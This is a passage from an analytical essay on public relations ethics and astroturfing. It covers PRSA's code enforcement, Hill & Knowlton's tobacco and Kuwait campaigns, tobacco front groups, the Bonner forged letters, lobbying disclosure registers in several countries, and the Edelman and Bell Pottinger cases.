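Lumen Learning's *Origins of PR ethics and the Hill & Knowlton controversy* points out that agencies could not join PRSA. The code therefore applied to an agency's campaign only through any individual members who worked on it. Whitman and Guthrie do not say whether the people behind the period's best-known front groups were members, and they mention no complaint about any of them. Because the files are closed, an outsider cannot tell whether nobody complained or PRSA heard a complaint and dismissed it. An outsider can still ask whether the code covered what these groups did and whether its penalty would have mattered.

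The oldest case is the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill and Knowlton, the agency of the publicist John W. Hill, helped cigarette makers found it in 1953, as medical studies began linking smoking to cancer and heart disease. According to Browning, the committee argued that the science was unsettled, without insisting that cigarettes were safe, and worked to get that uncertainty into news coverage. Hill and Knowlton kept the account until 1969. A rule on front groups fits this case awkwardly, because the sponsor was fairly open, with "Tobacco Industry" in the committee's name, and the deception was mainly about the state of the evidence. A duty of accuracy covers that deception better than a duty to disclose clients, but enforcing it would have required a panel of publicists to rule on a medical dispute.

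Citizens for a Free Kuwait is a much clearer case. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old known only as Nayirah told a congressional human rights caucus that Iraqi troops had pulled babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and left them to die. Months later, journalists revealed that she was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Hill and Knowlton had arranged the hearing for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, which got most of its money from the exiled Kuwaiti government, according to Grunig's *Public relations and international affairs*. Grunig cites a book by the journalist Susan Trento, who reported that the agency supplied and coached witnesses, wrote testimony and filled the room with reporters. The agency also ran rallies at 21 colleges and spent more than $1 million on polling. By the time American forces attacked Iraq, it had received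 $10.7 million from the group.

The campaign misled people about who was behind the organisation and who the witness was. Human rights groups later discredited the incubator story. PRSA had just replaced its code, in 1989, with one that put more weight on truthful communication and on a duty to "safeguard the democratic process", and the campaign was a good test of the new wording. Lumen Learning reports that the affair led to calls for PRSA to hold the agency and its staff to the code, but Whitman and Guthrie do not discuss it.

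Grunig doubts that the campaign caused the war. He quotes Trento's view that politicians and journalists were already receptive and wanted something to cite. If so, the deception gained the client less than one would expect from its fame. But the agency's $10.7 million did not depend on whether the campaign led to war, and a publicist deciding whether to take the account would have weighed that sum against the possible loss of a PRSA membership.

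The other two groups worked for Philip Morris, the cigarette company. In 1993 the agency Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance with the company's money to organise smokers against smoking restrictions. Its members were real people with a real interest in the subject, so in the first section's terms they were an authentic public that a corporate sponsor had assembled.

The same year another agency, APCO, created the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The US Environmental Protection Agency had recently classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer, and Philip Morris wanted to discredit the finding. APCO's launch plan was to make the coalition a "credible source for reporters" who were questioning scientific studies, and to get the public to question them "from the grassroots up". A former governor of New Mexico chaired it. The coalition also took up other scientific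 controversies, such as global warming, because a group that talked only about smoke would have been easily linked to a tobacco company.

The 1963 provisions covered a body like this almost exactly, but the evidence was in Philip Morris's and APCO's own planning papers, which no judicial panel could have demanded in 1993. Those papers are now in public archives of tobacco documents.

A later figure suggests that the code was unlikely to apply to anyone on these accounts. In 2011 only 14 of Burson-Marsteller's 2,200 employees worldwide, or 0.6 per cent, belonged to PRSA, according to *PR and Communications Pros Haven't We Learned Anything About Disclosure*, a post by PRSA's chair at the time (Fiske, 2011). A team of ten chosen at random would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including even one member. Real teams are not random, and many of those employees worked outside the United States.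 The share may also have been higher in 1993, but it would have to have been many times higher before the code's coverage stopped being a serious problem.

### Why PRSA gave up

In 1999 PRSA hired the Ethics Resource Center, a Washington consultancy, to help it revise the code, and asked members what they wanted. The answers conflicted:

| Who answered | What they said about enforcement |
|---|---|
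| Interviews, three focus groups and 300 telephone responses, April 1999 | The current provisions did not work, but should stay because they improved the image of public relations. |
| 20 of PRSA's leaders, by post, August 1999 | The code should be enforceable, with varying degrees of punishment. Members should identify clients and front groups. |
| Delegates to PRSA's Assembly, October 1999 | Evenly divided between strong enforcement and voluntary compliance. |
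| About 240 people in 18 focus groups, November 1999 | Enforcement was desirable but might not be practical. |
| 2,099 members, by post, February 2000 | 76 per cent would revoke membership for failing to meet the code's standards. |

The 76 per cent may overstate support among members, because only about a tenth of those who received the survey returned it, and people who will answer 79 questions about ethics probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do. It is also easier to support expulsion in principle than to pay for the lawyers, although 66 per cent of respondents did want PRSA to spend money on applying its standards. The Assembly delegates, whose approval the new code needed, were split.

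Whitman and Guthrie say the argument went on through three years of revision, and that the punitive approach survived until a week before the draft went to the board and the Assembly. They say the decision depended on whether PRSA wanted to be known for how many people it expelled each year or for educating and inspiring its members. This was a strange way to frame the choice, since PRSA had expelled almost nobody. A more realistic alternative was a system that produced more findings and published them.

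PRSA's defenders say it stopped enforcing its code mainly because the complaints were mostly groundless, it had no licence to take away, and it risked being sued. Cherenson wrote that enforcement could not return unless the industry accepted licensing or paid for a legal fund to deal with people who felt wrongly accused. He cited the Society of Professional Journalists, which had settled a lawsuit for a large sum after naming people in a teaching document on ethics.

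The legal worry is reasonable for an association that depends on its members' fees. Vallbona wanted some offenders expelled but also accepted that every case carried legal risk, and one of her readers pointed out that rivals could use false complaints to destroy each other. But the journalists' case is not a close parallel, because naming people in teaching material is different from publishing a decision after a hearing at which the accused could reply. PRSA could also have started with cases where the documents were already public, as they largely were for Citizens for a Free Kuwait by 1992.

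Steven Silvers, who had been a PRSA member for 23 years, replied more bluntly to Cherenson in 2009. He said most people in the business thought the code irrelevant, if they knew about it at all, and objected to PRSA condemning "malpractice" in an authoritative voice when it could do nothing about it. If PRSA believed that only licences or a legal fund could make the code enforceable, he wrote, then it didn't understand how public relations works. Presumably he meant that a society of publicists ought to know how to use publicity. Cherenson answered by comparing PRSA to a lighthouse whose light others were free to ignore.

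I find Silvers more persuasive on the publicity ban than on the code as a whole.

By publishing its findings, PRSA could have penalized members even if they resigned, but it still would have had no authority over agency staff who had never joined.

The 2000 code left PRSA's directors one power, to bar or expel anyone whom a court has convicted, or a government agency has sanctioned, for something that also violates the code. Six of the 11 earlier sanctions had come by this route, which is inexpensive and fairly safe legally because the state has already done the investigating. It was nearly useless against front groups, however. The code condemned astroturfing, but after *Harriss* and *Noerr*, hiding a domestic sponsor from the public often broke no law, so PRSA would have no conviction or sanction to act on.

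Other associations kept their enforcement procedures, but this did not guarantee results. The Canadian Public Relations Society still gives a judicial and ethics committee the power to enforce its code, but some of the society's members think the enforcement is too weak, according to *The Recent Narrative*. The International Public Relations Association adopted a code of ethics in Athens in 1965, and its archive contains no record of it using its codes to discipline anyone over the next 37 years.

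### Would a licence have helped?

Licensing would make it illegal to practise public relations without the state's permission, as it is to practise medicine. Edward Bernays argued for it late in life. The case for it follows fairly directly from PRSA's failures. The rules would bind everyone doing the work, including the other 2,186 people at Burson-Marsteller. A publicist could not escape them by resigning, because working without a licence would be illegal. A state board could also have legal power to demand documents, and it would not depend on members' fees to defend its decisions in court.

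The main objection is constitutional. Cherenson noted that the First Amendment broadly protects public relations, and the work is largely speaking, writing and petitioning officials for other people. In *Harriss* the Supreme Court had narrowed even a duty to register and report, partly because it affected those freedoms. Requiring permission to do such work for pay would restrict them far more. It would also let a state government decide who may run campaigns against it, and a board could abuse that power even if most of its decisions were sensible.

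Licensing would also be difficult in practice because definitions of public relations vary widely, as Browning notes, and scholars still dispute whether it counts as a profession. The work is harder to identify than a surgeon's, because lawyers, lobbyists, advertising agencies and a company's own staff can all set up a citizens' group. APCO began as an offshoot of a law firm. A narrow licence would shift the work to neighbouring trades, while a broad one might cover a charity's press officer or a volunteer who accepts expenses.

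Licensing would also have helped more with punishing publicists than with detecting hidden sponsors. A state board could have barred a publicist from practising over the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, but only after someone suspected that Philip Morris was behind it. The licence would have belonged to the publicist, so Philip Morris could have hired a replacement. A law requiring sponsors to disclose their payments would have put the duty on the company that wanted the campaign, and the state would not have had to decide who counts as a publicist.

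## Paid grassroots firms and the lobbying registers since 1984

In 1984 Jack Bonner opened Bonner & Associates, a Washington firm that supplied companies with letters and calls from constituents to their legislators. In grassroots lobbying, as the trade calls it, a firm gets members of the public to press officials instead of approaching the officials directly. Carl Byoir had offered this as one service among many, but by the 1980s there was an industry of firms that specialized in it. In *The formation of a grassroots industry*, the sociologist Edward Walker (2014) dates most of the industry's growth to the 1970s and 1980s.

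For his book *Grassroots for Hire*, Walker compiled a list of these firms, and his assistants phoned all of them. They confirmed that 233, or 32.9 per cent, were still operating in 2008, which implies that he had listed about 700. The rest had disconnected numbers or never answered. Some had probably merged or moved, but turnover on this scale weakens an informal check on deception, because a firm that may not exist in ten years has less reason to protect its reputation.

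Corporations are the industry's largest group of clients and its largest source of revenue, according to Walker's *Corporate grassroots* (2014). About 39 per cent of Fortune 500 companies appeared on the client list of at least one paid grassroots firm, and 12 per cent appeared on more than two lists. Wal-Mart, IBM, AT&T and Pfizer were among the companies listed most often. These figures are probably too low, since a company that wanted to hide a campaign would be unlikely to let its consultants name it as a client.

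### How a campaign is built

A campaign usually starts with a list of the few legislators who might change their votes, since the client rarely needs the whole legislature. The firm then looks for people or groups those legislators would hate to offend, such as their own voters or, better still, the local chapter of a veterans' or civil rights group.

The firm then recruits people by phone, post or email. A caller reads a short script about the bill and asks whether the person agrees. If so, the caller offers to put them through to the member's office or draft a letter for them to sign. The firm collects the letters, preferably with varied wording, and makes sure they arrive before the vote.

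This process can be carried out honestly, but every step allows for deception. The script can leave out the client or misdescribe the bill. The drafter can add opinions that the signer never expressed. An employee who is short of letters can fabricate them without anyone's agreement to sign.

Walker's *Grassroots for Hire* uses interviews, surveys and public records to study when consultants' campaigns become astroturf. In his account, a paid campaign can find real supporters for a company. It becomes astroturf when it hides its sponsor, makes fraudulent claims or relies heavily on rewards to get people to take part. He also concludes that unethical campaigns often fail. If so, *G*, the extra gain from deception, is often small, and most sponsors would do as well by campaigning openly. But outsiders mostly learn about the deceptive campaigns that exposure ruined, and those that stayed hidden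 may have done better.

### The gap in the American register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 replaced the 1946 law that the Supreme Court had narrowed in *Harriss*. It requires paid lobbyists to register if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. They or their firms then report their clients, subjects and income. The act does not require anyone to disclose what they spend on stirring up constituents, according to *Forged letters went unreported*, an Associated Press story reposted by Electricity Forum. A bill that addressed grassroots spending died in the Senate in 1994 after conservative and religious groups objected, and the drafters of the 1995 act left the subject out.

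Charities already had to report their grassroots lobbying to the tax authorities, as the Center for Effective Government pointed out, but companies and the firms they hired did not.

In January 2007 the Senate took up a lobbying reform bill that would have closed the gap. Section 220 defined a "grassroots lobbying firm" as anyone whom a client paid to get the public to contact federal officials and who received or spent at least $25,000 on this in a quarter. Such a firm would have to register within 45 days of agreeing to do the work and report its spending every quarter. Messages from an organisation to its own members did not count. Robert Bennett, a Republican from Utah, moved to strike the section, and the Congressional Record (2007) prints the debate and the letters he collected in support.

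Bennett, who had been a congressional aide and a lobbyist, thought Congress needed no protection from phony campaigns. He said staff recognise them in "about 3 nanoseconds" because the letters are identical and some senders admit they know nothing about the issue. One office where he worked put such mail in a separate sack and threw it away.

That is good evidence about crude campaigns, but Bennett could not know how many better ones he had failed to detect. Recognising that somebody organised the mail also doesn't show who paid for it. And throwing the mail away means ignoring the people who signed the cards, some of whom presumably meant what they signed.

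His complaints about the drafting were stronger. The National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, worked through the text and found that it did much more than regulate firms. It also widened the definition of an ordinary lobbyist, and it removed grassroots work from the exemption for organisations that spent less than $10,000 a quarter. A local activist would therefore have to register if she met four conditions:

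- She drew any salary.
- She spent more than a fifth of her time on grassroots work.
- Her appeals reached more than 500 people who were not paying members.
- She contacted a federal office more than once in the quarter.

Her group might have spent only a dollar on the appeal. The Senate had just raised the maximum fine for breaking the lobbying law from $50,000 to $200,000, so a small group's lawyer might well have advised it to keep quiet.

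Dianne Feinstein of California defended the section's purpose but admitted that the section could be clearer. In her speech, she gave the spending threshold as both $25,000 and $50,000. She described an oil company that pays for a group that seems to promote alternative fuels, and asked how the public was supposed to know who was behind it. She said real grassroots groups tend to be "money poor but people rich", while astroturf is the reverse. She offered to narrow the definitions when the two houses negotiated a final text. Bennett replied that if the section was that badly written, the Senate should delete it.

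The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that asking the government for something is core political speech, and that being paid to help others do so does not reduce the protection. A law that burdens such speech must serve a compelling purpose, fit that purpose closely, and use the least drastic means available. The ACLU saw "little if any record" that grassroots lobbying needed regulating. Two Republican lawyers whom Bennett quoted went further, calling contact between citizens and Congress the opposite of the lobbying in the Abramoff scandal, the corruption affair that had prompted the bill.

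This was a poor example. Jack Abramoff lobbied for Indian tribes with casinos, and his associate Ralph Reed, a political organiser, had used those tribes' money to rally Christian opponents of gambling against rival casinos. Reed's recruits were sincere, but many would have been appalled to learn who was paying. Feinstein named both men in the debate, though the ACLU was right that Congress had gathered little evidence of how common such arrangements were.

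The Senate voted 55 to 43 on 18 January to remove the section, and the Center for Competitive Politics, in *Senate Rejects Grassroots Lobbying Disclosure* (2007), called the result a victory for the right to discuss politics without government interference. The rest of the bill then passed 96 to 2. Public Citizen, in *Senate Heeds Voters’ Call to End Corruption and Passes Sweeping Reform Bill*, regretted the loss but noted that the bill still strengthened disclosure by "stealth" coalitions. That helps when companies lobby Congress directly under a bland collective name, but it does little about a firm that only telephones voters.

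### Naming the sponsor or naming the citizen

Opponents of disclosure can also appeal to a right to speak anonymously, which the Supreme Court upheld in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* in 1995. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, in 1988. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. The Court struck down Ohio's rule. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that an author may fear retaliation, or may want readers to judge an argument without knowing who made it. He wrote that Ohio could punish lies directly without requiring every pamphleteer to be identified.

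McIntyre's leaflets look a little like astroturf, since they were attributed to concerned parents but were mostly the work of one parent, with some help from her son and a friend. But she had no client. The usual reply to the anonymity objection starts from this difference, because a register can name whoever pays for a campaign without naming anyone who joins it. If a coal lobby hires a firm to phone a thousand residents, the register can name the lobby without identifying the residents.

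In a footnote, the Court in *McIntyre* distinguished *Harriss* because secret dealings by lobbyists with direct access to representatives may look corrupt. A grassroots firm fits neither case neatly, since it takes money like a lobbyist but may never meet a member of Congress. *McIntyre* therefore does not settle whether something like Section 220 would have survived, though Bennett was sure that it would not.

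The reply is weaker when the sponsor is a group of vulnerable people. In 1958 the Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose members risked losing their jobs or worse. A rule requiring the names of all the donors behind a campaign would conflict with that decision, but requiring only the organisation's name, or the names of companies and very large contributors, would mostly avoid the conflict.

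Section 220 did not clearly separate hired firms from employees of non-profit groups. The National Right to Life Committee read it to mean that the part-time director of a local affiliate could have become a "grassroots lobbying firm" in her own name by placing one full-page newspaper advertisement. A narrower text could have exempted such employees and kept the reporting duty for hired firms and their clients. That would have answered most of the practical objections, but not the ACLU's basic objection that people should not have to report political speech to the government.

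### The Bonner letters

Bonner's firm supplied the missing evidence two years later. In June 2009 the House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a coal industry lobby, opposed it. The coalition's main grassroots contractor, a communications firm called the Hawthorn Group, hired Bonner & Associates on 10 June. The contract was verbal, according to Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner’s Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009), which drew on documents that Bonner gave to a House committee.

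Hawthorn sent Bonner an email headed "Ready to Rumble" that listed seven Democrats who might vote no and the kinds of groups whose letters might persuade them. Four more votes against the bill would have defeated it in the House.

Tom Perriello, a new congressman from Virginia, received forged letters in the name of Creciendo Juntos, a Hispanic community group in his district. Scientific American's *Were anti-climate bill letters penciled in coal?* quotes one of the group's leaders: "They stole our name. They stole our logo." The forger had also invented a person and a job title. Other forgeries used the names of the NAACP, a women's organisation and groups for the elderly. Two Pennsylvania Democrats, Kathy Dahlkemper and Christopher Carney, also received forged letters.

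Investigators had confirmed at least 14 forgeries by September, Roll Call reported in *Investigators Find Another Forged Climate Change Letter* (2009). The three members had received 58 letters from the campaign, according to DeSmog's *Five More Forged Letters Uncovered From Bonner & Associates’ Work for ACCCE* (2009), and the committee was checking the rest, so the total may have been higher.

Bonner's firm discovered 13 of the forgeries on 22 June, four days before the vote, as DeSmog reported in *Bonner & Associates Coached Employees To Lie To Generate Letters to Congress* (2009). Its client, the coal group, learned of them two days later. Neither told the members concerned before the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 on 26 June, and the firm began to contact them only on 13 July. Perriello voted for the bill anyway. Dahlkemper and Carney voted against it, but both represented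 conservative districts and might have done so without any letters.

At a hearing in October, Bonner told the committee that he had not known whether the three were swing votes. The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote* reports that the chairman, Edward Markey, then read out Hawthorn's email. Much of the testimony blamed a single temporary employee, whom the firm had dismissed. That may be true of the forgeries, but the firm's ordinary methods were also doubtful. DeSmog, a website critical of the fossil fuel industry, accused the firm of coaching its callers to mislead the groups they called, and Mother Jones concluded from the documents that deception was standard procedure.

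The clearest penalties were commercial. The temporary employee lost the job, and the coal group stopped using the firm, as DeSmog reported in *ACCCE Coal Lobby Drops Bonner & Associates Over Forged Letters* (2009). Bonner adopted a "no forgery" policy. The coal group apologised for the deception and said it was outraged at its subcontractor. It had kept quiet about the forgeries for two days when the information might have affected the vote, and its main penalty for that was bad publicity.

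Forgery is easier to detect than a front group because the forger has to use a name whose owner can object. Creciendo Juntos was the kind of injured party that the Public Relations Society of America's ethics process never had in front-group cases. Once Congress became interested, it could call witnesses, as Hugo Black's committee had done in 1935, and ask for emails.

It is less clear that Section 220 would have helped. Its 45-day deadline, counted from 10 June, would have fallen on 25 July, a month after the vote, so Bonner could have obeyed the law without Congress learning of the contract in time. A small operation aimed at a few dozen local groups might also have fallen below the thresholds for money or audience. Conservative groups had complained in 2007 that the reporting duty would show their opponents where they planned to campaign. This is a real drawback, but legislators can only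 use the information before they vote, and a deadline late enough to keep campaign plans from opponents would also keep deception hidden from legislators.

A register would have given Perriello's staff a reason to check the letters, by showing that a firm working for the coal industry was collecting them in his district. The staff might then have called a few of the signatories, although the register itself could not have shown that the letters were false.

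### Registers that cover grassroots campaigns

Some other places require disclosure of paid grassroots campaigns. Washington State's voters approved such a rule in 1972, and the state's supreme court upheld it two years later. The European Union's Transparency Register covers grassroots initiatives. The table compares these registers with the two best-documented national registers outside the United States.

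| Register | Who must register | Paid grassroots campaigns | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Paid lobbyists with repeated contacts and a fifth of their time on lobbying | Not covered | Fine of up to $200,000 |
| Washington State | Also sponsors of grassroots campaigns above a spending threshold | Covered | Civil fines |
| Canada, federal | Consultants, and employers whose staff lobby for eight hours in four weeks | Covered, even with no direct contact | Fine of up to $200,000 |
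| European Union | Organisations that want certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners | Covered | Removal from the register and loss of access |
| United Kingdom | Consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for a client | Not covered | Fine of up to £7,500 |

The Canadian rule is the most useful comparison with Section 220. The Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Applicability of the Lobbying Act to Grass-roots Communications* explains that people with a significant paid role in a campaign may have to register even if they never approach an official. Registrants must name the client or employer and list grassroots communication among their techniques, but their monthly reports cover only prearranged conversations with senior officials. A reader of the register can therefore learn that a company is using a grassroots campaign on a given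 subject, but may learn little about what the campaign tells people.

Since 19 January 2026, Canada has required employers to register once their staff together lobby for eight hours in four weeks, down from 32 hours. By 5 May the register had gained 211 new organisations and companies, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), and in March it listed a record 8,644 active lobbyists.

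Enforcement has not kept up. In the year to March 2026, lobbyists filed 1,148 registrations and 2,037 reports late, which is an offence. Consultants accounted for 95 per cent of the late new registrations. The commissioner cannot impose fines and has to refer serious cases to the police, who returned three files that year without laying charges. Democracy Watch, a campaign group, says she has caught 912 lobbyists breaking the law or the code since 2018 and let off 895 of them without naming them. She has asked the parliamentary committee that began reviewing the law in February 2026 for the power to impose fines and temporary bans.

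None of these figures measures deception. Registrations could reach a record because of more lobbying, a broader registration rule or better compliance, whether hidden sponsorship had risen or fallen. A fair test of whether a rule reduces hidden sponsorship would need an independent count of astroturf campaigns before and after the rule took effect, or in places with and without one.

Britain has far fewer lobbying rules to enforce. Its register dates from an act of 2014 and had 240 registrants in March 2025, according to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Business Plan 2025 to 2026* (2025). Over the previous year the registrar had issued 12 notices of intended penalties and started or continued 13 investigations. Consultants have to declare their clients but not whom they lobbied or about what. Firms too small to register for value-added tax are exempt, as are lobbyists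 who work directly for the company they represent. The parliamentary report *Lobbying and Influence* records that the authorities found no breach of the act after the former prime minister David Cameron and others lobbied ministers for the finance company Greensill Capital. A firm that organises letters from the public has nothing to declare unless it also contacts a minister or a permanent secretary, the top official in a department.

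Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, estimates that the register covers at most 4 per cent of lobbyists. Even if the registrar caught and fined every registered lobbyist who broke the rules, the expected fine for a rule-breaker picked at random from all lobbyists would be at most £300, which is 4 per cent of the £7,500 maximum. Raising the maximum fine tenfold would increase that limit to £3,000, while registering every lobbyist and keeping the present fine would increase it to £7,500.

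In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official body that advises on standards in public life, recommended a register of all lobbyists, including in-house staff, and suggested a maximum fine of £75,000, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026). Lobbyists would also have to disclose how their organisations are funded, which could expose a front group as soon as it sought a meeting. The Commission also recommended that ministers and officials refuse to meet unregistered lobbyists, according to Allott's *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026). This last proposal could do more than the fine, because a lobbyist can treat £75,000 as a business expense but cannot do the job without meetings. It would have less effect on a campaign that needs no meetings because it works only through constituents' letters.

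In October, the chair of the Ethics and Integrity Commission warned in *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* that momentum for reform had slowed. On 24 November, the Labour MP Phil Brickell complained in *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?*, published by Geoghegan (2026), that his own government had still not responded to the review.

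## Codes after 2000, one expulsion and the comparison with advertising

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) stopped enforcing its code in 2000 but continued to tell members what the code required. One of its examples of misconduct is astroturfing by a member who runs "letter-writing campaigns to legislators" for undisclosed interest groups. A 2004 advisory from its ethics board, *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups*, classes any help for groups with hidden sponsors as malpractice, even when the work is legal.

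The advisory recommends the term "front group" over "astroturfing" because AstroTurf is a registered trademark. Its examples are all imaginary. In one, farm interests sponsor a Coalition for Better Food to weaken rules on feedlot pollution. Others are puzzling, such as Citizens for Justice in the Workplace, which wants a higher minimum wage. The advisory mentions no secret backer, so a publicist might not see what the group has done wrong.

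On 27 August 2009, PRSA (2009) condemned five current practices as potential malpractice, including fake product reviews by an agency's interns and front groups in the debate over health care reform. It also listed "a lobbying firm sending letters on other organizations' letterhead", which fairly describes what Bonner & Associates had done that June. The statement named no firm. PRSA's chair, Michael Cherenson, argued that news organisations could take the legal risk of naming people, and asked whether members' fees should pay to find out if a PRSA member had worked on an agency's campaign. His concern about investigations is reasonable, but it is a weaker excuse for not naming Bonner, whose firm had already told the congressmen about the forgeries.

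Two years later PRSA did name an agency. Burson-Marsteller staff had been offering journalists stories about Google's privacy practices for a client they would not identify, later revealed to be Facebook. One volunteered to ghost-write an article for Christopher Soghoian, a blogger who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. Soghoian asked who was paying, got no answer and posted the emails online. PRSA's chair at the time, Fiske, wrote that the reported tactics were improper under the code, though very few of the agency's staff had ever agreed to follow it.

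The head of PRSA's ethics board also criticised two groups that claimed to speak for concert fans in a fight over ticket reselling. In PRSA's *Astroturfing Rears Its Ugly Head in Ticket-Scalping Battle*, she identifies Live Nation and StubHub as their covert backers. She also complains about their Washington public relations firms but doesn't name them. In both cases PRSA was commenting on what others had already uncovered.

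### Edelman, Wal-Mart and TransCanada

Edelman, later the world's largest public relations firm, twice got into trouble over grassroots campaigns for corporate clients. The first case began with the blog "Wal-Marting Across America", about a couple who drove a motorhome around the country and stayed in Wal-Mart car parks. BusinessWeek reported in October 2006 that the couple had financial help from Edelman. The money for the trip came from Working Families for Wal-Mart, a front group funded by the retailer, according to PR Watch's *Front Group's Fake Blog Just One of Wal-Mart's Recent Woes*. One of the travellers, a Washington Post photographer, later agreed to repay the group $2,200 for the couple's travel costs.

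The couple were real, so the deception was mainly about the sponsor. It is less clear whose idea the trip was. Richard Edelman, the firm's chief executive, wrote that Edelman had designed the tour. The blogger wrote in her last post that she had thought of it herself and had phoned her brother, who worked at Edelman, to ask about permission. The public relations consultant Holtz compared the two accounts in *Edelman-WalMart Update* and could not tell which was right. Edelman employees had also been posing as grassroots bloggers on two other pro-Wal-Mart sites, one of which attacked the company's "paid critics".

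Edelman was a governing member of the Word of Mouth Marketing Association and had helped write its ethics code, which told members never to obscure their identity. The association's chief executive, Andy Sernovitz, at first declined to act. PR Watch's *Wal-Mart / Edelman, Part Two* quotes him as saying, "We aren't the police. Associations don't punish." He also pointed out that PRSA had said nothing.

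By 1 November the association had changed course. MediaPost's *WOMMA Puts Edelman On Probation* reports that the association found a breach of its code and put Edelman under review for 90 days. The agency had to give assurances that the improper programmes had stopped, explain the incident to the executive committee, train its staff, set up systems to prevent a repeat, join future ethics programmes and document all of this. One of the association's own advisers had proposed a much stronger response in *Weighing in on Edelman Wal-Mart* (2006). He wanted an independent inquiry that would include consumer groups and the Federal Trade Commission, publish its report and also examine Wal-Mart's role.

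The association's review dealt only with the agency. Richard Edelman had said the error was "100% our responsibility" and "not the client's", and Ryan (2006), in *Wal-Mart PR firm pulls fake blog stunt, and runs for cover*, noted that taking the blame for such a large customer made business sense. Any agency that wants to keep an account has the same incentive, and a code that binds only agencies gives nobody a reason to investigate whether the client was also responsible.

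In November 2014 Greenpeace obtained more than 50 pages of Edelman's plans for TransCanada, which wanted to build the Energy East pipeline to carry oil from Alberta to Canada's east coast. InsideClimate News' *Why Is TransCanada Playing Hardball With Environmentalists?* reports that Edelman's main proposals were to recruit 35,000 supporters by the end of the year, answer hostile reports within an hour and research the pipeline's opponents. Edelman cited as a model an oil industry campaign that had produced more than 500,000 public comments supporting another pipeline.

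Most of that is ordinary campaigning if TransCanada's name is on it. The questionable part was a proposal to give research on opponents to friendly third parties, who could "put the pressure on, especially when TransCanada can't" (Weber, *TransCanada cuts ties with Edelman over campaign concerns*). The railroads had bought much the same service from Carl Byoir in the 1950s.

TransCanada said it had not used third parties in this way. The Narwhal's *Edelman and TransCanada Part Ways After Leaked Documents Expose Aggressive PR Attack* reports that it had also turned down a suggestion to secretly fund citizens' groups. The company did keep the supporters' website and the research on opponents. On 26 November the two companies announced they would not extend Edelman's contract beyond December. In a statement reproduced in Climate Investigations Center's *Edelman fired by TransCanada After Leaked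 Energy East Plan* (2014), Edelman called the strategy "both ethical and moral".

No trade body seems to have disciplined Edelman over the plan, and part of the trade press saw nothing wrong with it. O'Dwyer's *Edelman Gets Slammed for Doing PR* (2014) called it "basic PR" and described the passage about third parties as classic third-party endorsement. PRSA's advisory plainly condemned secret sponsorship, but a code is hard to enforce when experienced people in the trade see a plan like this as normal work. The only definite penalty was the lost contract, which resulted from a leak.

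### Bell Pottinger and the Guptas

The best-known expulsion of a firm by a trade body is that of Bell Pottinger, a London agency co-founded in 1987 by Tim Bell, who had advised Margaret Thatcher. The agency was used to controversial clients. In January 2016 it started working for Oakbay, a company owned by the Guptas, a wealthy South African family who were close to President Jacob Zuma and faced allegations of corruption. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Astroturfing, Twitterbots, Amplification* (2017) describes how emails leaked that year showed that the agency had planned to draw attention away from the family with a campaign for "economic emancipation". The campaign presented white-owned business as the country's real problem, and the phrase "white monopoly capital", which was already in circulation, spread widely on Twitter.

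The agency apologised on 6 July 2017. In a statement carried in Citi Business News' *South Africa*, it denied much of what critics alleged but called the social media campaign "inappropriate and offensive". It dismissed the partner in charge, suspended two employees and hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to review the account.

The Democratic Alliance, South Africa's main opposition party, complained about Bell Pottinger to the Public Relations and Communications Association (PRCA), a British trade body. Unlike PRSA, PRCA admits agencies as corporate members, and Bell Pottinger had joined in 2013. A committee of practitioners heard both sides in August. All seven voting members found breaches and recommended expulsion, and PRCA's board agreed. In early September the board rejected an appeal, expelled the agency and barred it from reapplying for at least five years. *Bell Pottinger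 thrown out of PRCA after 'bringing industry into disrepute'* (Burne James, 2017) reports that it was only the second agency PRCA had expelled in ten years. The first, Fuel PR, had given the media a case study under false pretences.

The ruling runs to three pages, and PRCA found breaches of four clauses:

| Clause | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Professional Charter, 1.1 | A programme run to the highest standards could not have caused such problems. |
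| Professional Charter, 4 | The work was "likely to inflame racial discord" and appeared to have done so. The committee did not believe that this was unintentional. |
| Public Affairs and Lobbying Code, 12 | The agency had failed to protect its own reputation and the profession's. Its chief executive, James Henderson, accepted that the work fell below its own standards. |
| Public Affairs and Lobbying Code, 13 | Senior managers had failed to supervise a sensitive campaign, and the press coverage had damaged the profession. |

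The committee made no finding about astroturfing, either on the use of fake accounts or on whether South Africans knew who was paying for the campaign. Its racial finding concerned the campaign's content and would have applied equally if the Guptas had put their name on every tweet. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's headline, *Bell Pottinger "incited racial hatred" in South Africa*, quotes words that do not appear in the ruling.

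Two of the other findings treat bad publicity as part of the offence, and the finding under clause 1.1 relies on the level of criticism the campaign provoked. On that reasoning, a front group that nobody exposes commits no offence, because it causes no bad publicity. PRCA did act, and quickly, unlike PRSA in most of its cases. But the decision gives agencies little guidance on whether they may run a quiet campaign for an anonymous client.

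### Who ran the fake accounts

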